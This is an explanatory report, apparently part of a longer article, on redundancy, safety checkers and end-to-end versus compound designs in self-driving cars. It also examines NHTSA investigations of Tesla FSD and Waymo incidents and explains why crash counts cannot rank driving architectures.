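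Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, relies on this kind of multiplication in *True Redundancy*. One channel uses cameras and the other uses radar and LiDAR. Mobileye argues that validating each channel takes tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that fuses the sensors early. If each channel failed once in 10,000 hours, independent channels would fail together about once in 100 million hours. But if they shared a tenth of their failures, they would fail together about once in 100,000 hours. Using different sensors should reduce the overlap, but testing the channels separately doesn't measure it.

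AutoAgent0's results fit this concern. Its checker uses an object detector from the planner BridgeDrive, with added modules for pedestrians and static obstacles. Across Fail2Drive's familiar and changed routes, the full system eliminated about 54% of UniAD's failures and 55% of SparseDriveV2's, but only 35% of BridgeDrive's. Shared perception errors could explain the smaller benefit for BridgeDrive. Its failures may also have been harder to fix, since it succeeded on 85% of routes without AutoAgent0.

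### A reliability model with shared failures

Drago and colleagues compared four redundant designs for highway driving in a mathematical model. In the main version, each complex part, such as a planner or monitor, fails about once in 100,000 hours. Of these failures, 12.5% are common-cause failures, which hit two or more parts at once. A part that fails gives wrong outputs in 30% of cases and goes silent in the rest. The stored emergency stop works 85% of the time.

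| Design | Arrangement | Result over 35,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Triple redundancy | Three complete driving systems vote | Keeps driving longest if healthy systems rarely disagree, but is the least safe if they often do |
| Separate monitor | One monitor checks the main and backup planners | Second safest for most of the period, but stops early |
| Layered checks | Each planner has its own checker | Safest, and keeps driving fairly long |
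| AD-EYE | A monitor sets limits for the main planner, and nothing checks the backup's plan | Less safe than the separate monitor, but keeps driving longer |

The safety ranking changes when the model runs until every car has either stopped safely or reached an unsafe state. AD-EYE is then the most likely to end in a safe stop, followed by the separate-monitor design. The layered design can keep driving after its backup fails, which leaves more time for a second failure. This matters less for a private car, which would take 96 years to reach 35,000 hours at an hour a day, than for a robotaxi, which would take six years at 16 hours a day.

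Surprisingly, a larger share of common-cause failures made the designs last longer and barely changed how often they ended safely. The model keeps each part's total failure rate fixed, so one shared failure replaces several separate ones and the first failure tends to come later. The result is no reason to ignore shared failures, because it depends on that fixed rate and the study varied the share only between 5% and about 20%, never setting it to zero. In the obstacle example, going from no shared misses to 5% makes joint misses about 50 times as frequent, while going from 5% to 20% makes them only four times as frequent.

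Drago and colleagues did not check the model against real vehicles, and they based its parameters partly on preliminary estimates. The model also treats failures as permanent, which fits a broken computer better than a network that misses one trailer and then detects the next car normally.

### Safer plans from the same network

DriveSafer (Sural and Rajkumar, May 2026) adds safety penalties to the training of the diffusion planner DiffusionDrive and a check on the finished plan. The penalties apply to paths that leave the drivable area, come too close to other road users or change acceleration abruptly. As in VAD, the penalty for closeness applies only within a set distance.

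When the model drives, it takes DiffusionDrive's best path and creates variants with slightly different headings, speeds and sideways positions. It adds the second- and third-ranked paths, scores all of them using a map and the network's own forecasts of other road users, and picks the safest. The changes can be small because, at 90 km/h, turning a path by 0.6 degrees moves its end point about 1 metre sideways after four seconds.

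| NAVSIM result | DiffusionDrive | DriveSafer |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a score of zero | 653 | 340 |
| Of these, scenes where the path left the drivable area | 448 | 154 |
| Other scenes with a score of zero | 205 | 186 |
| Collision avoidance score | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Progress score | 82.2 | 84.4 |
| Overall score | 88.1 | 90.3 |

Zero scores fell by 48%, but almost all of the improvement came from staying on the road. Zero scores for other reasons fell by only 9%. The map gives the check independent information about where the road ends, but the check's information about other cars comes from the network it is checking. Sural and Rajkumar did not test the training and the final check separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

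They also assume the car knows its map position accurately enough to locate itself within a lane. If the map is out of date or the position is wrong, the check could steer the car away from a good path. NAVSIM does not let the model drive, so the test doesn't show whether DriveSafer recovers from its own errors or how other drivers respond to it. DriveSafer has no closed-loop result yet, but *AutoAgent0* reports that the original DiffusionDrive succeeded in only 21% of scenarios on NavSafe-∞, a closed-loop benchmark of dangerous situations.

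### False alarms and needless braking

A checker that tests ten plans per second checks 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly rejects one good plan in 100,000, it raises a false alarm about every three hours. Each false alarm may make the car brake for no reason, and the driver behind may not react in time.

In Drago and colleagues' triple-redundancy design, disagreements between healthy systems can cancel out the benefit of the check. In the worst version, three healthy systems fail to agree about once in 10,000 hours, which triggers the stored emergency stop. Since 15% of these stops fail, a car that returned to service after each successful stop would reach an unsafe state about once in 67,000 hours from disagreements alone, which is more often than a single driving system breaks down.

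Waiting for several warnings in a row reduces false alarms but can delay a real one. *AutoAgent0* tests a monitor that slows the car after three consecutive signs that SparseDriveV2 is unsure of its plan. In one scene the warning didn't last long enough, and the car hit a pedestrian.

The same study added AutoAgent0's parts to SparseDriveV2 one by one on Fail2Drive. The figures are averages over familiar and changed routes.

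| Version | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 66.5 | 63.4 | 0.445 |
| With a rule-based checker | 69.1 | 60.0 | 0.095 |
| With corrections to the checker's object list | 76.0 | 74.0 | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 80.0 | 83.4 | 0.145 |
| With exact object positions for the checker | 81.4 | 90.3 | 0.110 |

The checker alone prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions but slightly lowered the success rate, because the car had no alternative to braking. On a subset of 34 routes, making the checker stricter by raising its pass mark from 0.43 to 0.84 eliminated collisions, but the car ran out of time on 12 routes instead of 2.

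Recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing an obstacle on the left, let the car finish more routes, but they also brought back some collisions because the car was moving again. A language model picks the manoeuvre, and the checker tests the resulting path before the car follows it. The language model typically took more than 4 seconds to answer, but the simulator paused while it waited, so the results leave out the danger of this delay.

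It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the checking itself, because SparseDriveV2 uses only cameras, while the checker's detector also uses LiDAR and radar. Giving the planner the LiDAR and radar data might have prevented some of the same collisions.

### When a helper hides a weak planner

AutoAgent0 helped weak planners most, which makes differences between planners harder to notice. On NavSafe-∞, it raised DiffusionDrive's success rate from 21.0% to 52.3% and SparseDriveV2's from 48.8% to 63.6%, so the gap between them shrank from 28 percentage points to 11. Bench2Drive's controller caused a similar problem when it steered for UniAD.

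Suppose a checker misses one in 100 unsafe plans. If a software update makes the planner produce ten times as many unsafe plans, the checker still catches 99% of them, but ten times as many get through. A short test of the whole car may show no change.

Developers can detect planning problems that a checker hides by testing the planner alone and counting how often the checker intervenes. With SparseDriveV2, the full AutoAgent0 system triggered a recovery about 20 times per kilometre. Fail2Drive's routes are unusually hard, but a car that needs recoveries this often has a planning problem even if it arrives safely.

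### Compound designs and purer end-to-end learning

Developers disagree about how much structure to put in and around a driving network. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), who leads General Motors' onboard autonomy work, makes the company's case for a compound design, which combines learned parts with explicit rules. Agarwal accepts that a pure end-to-end model can learn from large amounts of unlabelled driving and avoids losing information to a fixed object list. But such a model needs a lot of data and is hard to inspect and validate.

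Agarwal thinks guardrails make a pure end-to-end model safer but no easier to inspect. GM's design therefore also produces a readable list of objects and a map. The path generator uses these along with the learned features, and guardrails check that the path respects physical limits, stays within drivable space and keeps safety margins. The object list comes from the same sensor encoders as the path, so guardrails that rely on it may miss what the network misses.

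Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, argue for Mobileye's compound approach with an example about rare failures. If 1,000 rare situations each cause a network to fail once in a billion hours, the network fails once per million hours. A fleet of a million cars, each driven an hour a day, would encounter about one such situation a day. To reach ten million hours between failures, engineers would have to fix 900 of these situations, which Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate would take about three years.

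Even that is optimistic under their assumptions, because each fix makes the next failure rarer. Once only 100 situations remain, the fleet meets one every ten days, and the whole process would take about six years. But the example assumes that each fix helps in only one situation. Supporters of end-to-end learning expect networks to generalise, which would shorten the process.

Proponents of purer end-to-end learning argue that people can't write down good driving as rules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the company's older modular system was easier to debug, but "codifying human values was really difficult". How far a car should move into the oncoming lane to give a cyclist room, for example, depends on the traffic, the road and how the cyclist is riding. Wayve, a British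 developer, argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities.

This argument applies to checkers too. A rule against crossing a solid line would trap a car behind a broken-down lorry, and every exception engineers add is another rule they can get wrong. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also concede that an object list may leave out something important, and suggest that a compound system could include a part that bypasses the list.

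The two sides differ less in practice than in their slogans. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems brings risks. Yet Waymo also trains its main model end to end, but adds readable objects and the validation layer. Wayve still has a check outside the network in its London service with Uber, where a trained driver stays in the car to supervise, according to IoT Insider. None of the company posts includes a controlled comparison of the designs.

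## What do crashes on public roads show about architecture?

More than 3 million Teslas in the United States can run software that the company describes as end-to-end, so there is now a lot of experience with it on public roads. Carmakers must report many crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. These reports can reveal a recurring failure mode, but they seldom contain enough information to trace it to a part of the network.

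### Which cars on the road use end-to-end models

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the most widely used end-to-end driving system. It switched to a single network with version 12 in 2024, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. The driver picks a destination, and the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises and stays responsible. Tesla's robotaxis, which started operating in Austin in June 2025, rely only on cameras, as FSD does.

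Other companies are moving to end-to-end models too. Rivian has presented plans to train them on data from its own fleet, and Mercedes-Benz is working with NVIDIA. Wayve and Waymo also train their main models end to end.

NVIDIA has released an open-source driving model that researchers can inspect, but Tesla has not. Nebot and Berrio Perez can say only that the latest version of Tesla's FSD "potentially" combines several models. The regulator, NHTSA, had to ask Tesla how FSD resolves conflicts between its map and its cameras, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Outsiders know which sensors the car has, but not exactly where the route information enters the network or how the planning decoder works.

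### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA began investigating FSD in poor visibility in October 2024, after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The agency is also reviewing six more recent incidents.

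The alleged defect is in FSD's degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect the problem or didn't warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

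Tesla's removal of radar is the architectural choice most directly linked to a public investigation. The company began dropping radar in mid-2021. Radar works in glare and is much less affected by fog and dust than a camera, so it gives a car another way to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead. Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA describes the document as apparently relevant to the limits of a vision-only system and asks for everything related to it. The title is suggestive, but the request does not describe the document's contents.

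Even so, missing radar isn't the only possible cause:

- **The detector.** NHTSA asked for the training data and classification thresholds of two versions of Tesla's "Vision Failsafe", so this part appears to be a learned classifier. A threshold set high to avoid false alarms would also delay real ones.
- **The warning.** In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver could miss an alert that the system gave in time.
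- **The fusion.** Adding radar would help only if the network learned to use it, and laboratory tests show that fusion networks don't always make good use of a working sensor.

By Tesla's own analysis, an update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes, but probably would not have helped in the other six.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, before Tesla released version 12, so it probably involved the older software with its hand-written code. It may still be evidence about driving with cameras alone, but it is poor evidence about end-to-end networks.

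NHTSA has also asked Tesla for any validation work in reduced visibility from before and after the switch to cameras. If Tesla ran both versions on the same roads, the results would be the closest thing to a controlled ablation in any of these investigations. The answers were due on 12 August 2026. No finding of a defect had become public by early December.

### Red lights and opposing lanes

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate investigation into FSD breaking traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. The incidents caused 23 injuries and no deaths. In six of the crashes, the car ran a red light at a junction and collided with other traffic.

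The sensor set is a much weaker explanation here, since a camera is the right sensor for reading a traffic light. The table lists other possible causes. They are hypotheses based on how driving models fail in experiments, and NHTSA has not endorsed any of them.

| Alleged behaviour | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Enters a junction on red | Perception misses the light or misreads its colour; the planner gives the light too little weight |
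| Stops at a red light, then sets off too early | The network responds to another lane's signal, or to other cars setting off |
| Turns into an opposing lane | Perception misses the lane markings; the plan cuts the corner towards the next route point |
| Goes straight on from a turn-only lane | Perception misses the arrows; the route instruction comes too late for a lane change |

Gaps in the training data could contribute to all four. In some complaints, drivers reported that the car's display showed the wrong signal, which suggests a perception error. In other incidents, the car stopped completely before driving into the junction. It may have detected the red light and then lost track of it, or stopped for some other reason.

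Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. Tesla's cars have the same cameras at every intersection, so something about this one must matter too, such as an unusual layout of the lights or an error in the map. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the issue there, but does not specify how in its summary. If Tesla corrected a map entry, the map was probably at fault, and if it added recordings of the intersection to the training data, a gap in the data is more likely.

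The reports of cars in opposing lanes describe an error much like TransFuser's tendency to steer toward a route target point beyond a turn. But a driver who cuts a corner follows the same path, and a network that copied such drivers might too. Without knowing how FSD receives its route, nobody outside Tesla can tell whether the two errors have the same cause.

By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports that might relate to the alleged defect. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some of Tesla's answers to 23 February, after Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand. No outcome of this investigation was public by early December 2026 either.

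In a newer case, NHTSA received a petition on 23 September 2026 alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts the number of cars at about 1,000 and lists four incidents, none of them a crash. The petitioner's evidence is three links to videos. NHTSA opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, the cars may have missed the signs, lacked information about when the limit applies, or learned from people who speed past schools.

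### When "engaged" does not mean "caused"

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver had told police the car's self-driving software, FSD, was on. It was on, but the car's data showed that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026).

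The street had a 30 mph limit and ended at a junction where through traffic has to turn right. The car was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed. At that speed, a turn with a radius of 10 metres needs roughly ten times the sideways acceleration that ordinary tyres can provide, so no steering plan could have kept the car on the road. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. A database that records only whether FSD was engaged would not distinguish this crash from one in which the network drove into a wall by itself.

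Crash statistics can also miss crashes that FSD helped cause. If FSD swerves towards a barrier, the driver grabs the wheel, and the car hits another vehicle eight seconds later, FSD was off at impact but started the chain of events. NHTSA requires carmakers to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Tesla's published safety statistics use 5 seconds, according to a June 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office to NHTSA, so they would leave this crash out.

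### Autopilot, FSD and the redacted reports

Tesla also sells Autopilot, an older and simpler system that mainly keeps the car in its lane and at a set speed. In a separate investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA identified 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path, 13 of them fatal. The agency was largely concerned that drivers had stopped paying attention when the car met something Autopilot couldn't handle. Adding these crashes to FSD's record would mix two products and, in many cases, two architectures.

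Yet the public reports often make it impossible to tell whether Autopilot or FSD was engaged. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that an ongoing investigation had found three more deadly US crashes in which one of the two systems was engaged. The headline names both because, as Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* explains, Tesla removes the software version and the description of what happened from nearly all of its public reports.

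Electrek, a news site openly critical of Tesla's secrecy, identifies crashes by matching the remaining fields, such as the city, vehicle and time, with local news. By 15 October it had identified nine fatal crashes this way. In Lake Mary, Florida, a Model 3 was stationary in a motorway lane with driver assistance engaged when a lorry hit it from behind. The public fields fit three explanations. The network might have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or stopped and failed to restart, like the CARLA models with the inertia problem. The system might also have stopped on purpose because the driver was unresponsive.

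In August 2026, a 2021 Model Y crossed the median in Vineland, New Jersey, and killed an oncoming driver. Tesla's report lists the system as "Verified Engaged", according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026). Electrek found that among Tesla driver-assistance crashes for which the car's movement is public, the most common type is leaving the lane or the road. Both Autopilot and FSD steer the car, so we can't tell from this which one has the problem.

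A description of a crash can considerably change how the crash is interpreted. In May 2026 Tesla released the descriptions of all 17 crashes it had reported for its robotaxis, and Electrek concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them.

### The same failure with more sensors

Waymo's robotaxis combine cameras, LiDAR and radar, which should make them less vulnerable to glare, but they still make serious mistakes. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its driving software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing lights and extended stop arms.

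A school bus is one of the easiest objects on the road to detect, and LiDAR measures its shape and distance well. A system that passes a stopped bus is therefore more likely to have misread the signals or misapplied the rule than to have missed the bus. According to the letter from Senator Markey's office, former Tesla workers who labelled training videos have described Teslas passing a school bus with its stop arm out. If camera-only cars and cars with three kinds of sensor both do this, the choice of sensors probably isn't the main cause.

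The letter also cites an April 2026 news report in which officials said that five Waymos had blocked first responders during a shooting. Crash statistics wouldn't include this incident because there was no collision.

### Why crash counts cannot rank architectures

Tesla files about 85% of all US crash reports for driver-assistance systems, nearly 4,000 in total. Electrek points out that Tesla's systems probably also drive more miles than anyone else's. NHTSA does not require companies to report those miles with their crashes, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

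Miles alone would not be enough either, because some roads are more dangerous than others. Suppose two designs each drive 100 million miles.

| Design | Motorway miles (millions) | Crashes per million | City miles (millions) | Crashes per million | Total crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.2 | 10 | 1.2 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 0.1 | 90 | 1.0 | 91 |

Design B is safer on both types of road but has three times as many crashes, because it mostly drives in cities.

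Human supervision distorts the count even more. If a network makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and an attentive driver corrects 99 of them, one crash remains. A driverless car that makes only five such errors over the same distance could have five crashes, so the network that makes 20 times as many errors would look safer. Comparing the crash counts of FSD and a robotaxi therefore partly measures how well Tesla's drivers supervise the system.

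NHTSA's investigations cover every version of FSD, including those from before the switch to a single network. A crash count for FSD therefore combines at least two architectures and many sets of trained weights, which also makes it hard to attribute the crashes to one architecture.

The reports may also be late or incomplete. According to Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla over handling of Autopilot and FSD*, NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had submitted many reports months after the crash, although the rules allow one or five days. In the visibility case, Tesla described gaps in its data and labels that kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

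Tesla's published comparisons have similar weaknesses. The company compared crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. It also compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and has fewer safety features. Both choices make FSD look safer, regardless of its architecture.

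### What data would reveal the cause

NHTSA has asked for much of what an analyst would need. For each crash in the traffic-law case, it wants a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and shows which signals and lane markings the system detected, whether these conflicted with the map, the car's planned actions, and what the driver did. In the visibility case, it has also asked for video and pictures of the planned path.

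For a car that ran a red light, engineers could use such data in four steps:

1. Collect the sensor logs, the route and map data, the driver's inputs and the exact software version.
2. Feed the logs into the same software and check that it produces the same plan. If it doesn't, something is missing from the logs.
3. Examine the intermediate outputs, such as the detected colour of the light.
4. Replay the scene with one thing changed. If correcting the colour makes the car stop, perception is the likely cause. If the car still plans to go, engineers can change the route input or replace the planner.

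The third step can mislead when the network is trained as a whole. TransFuser's planner, for example, doesn't use the map that the same network predicts. If FSD's display works in a similar way, a red light shown correctly on the screen doesn't prove that the planner received that information. The fourth step is more reliable if engineers change the features that the planner receives.

NHTSA has asked one question of this kind. It wants Tesla to assess, for each crash in poor visibility, whether "direct photon counting", a camera-processing method that Tesla promotes as a solution to glare, would have improved detection and the car's response. Tesla could answer by running the camera data from each crash through the new processing, if it kept that data in a sufficiently raw form.

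Replaying a crash can locate a fault, but determining whether the architecture or the training data caused it requires a controlled ablation, in which both versions of the network drive through the scene in closed loop. Radar is harder to test this way, because a car without it has no radar data to replay. Tesla would need test cars that carry both cameras and radar and drive into the same glare, fog and dust.
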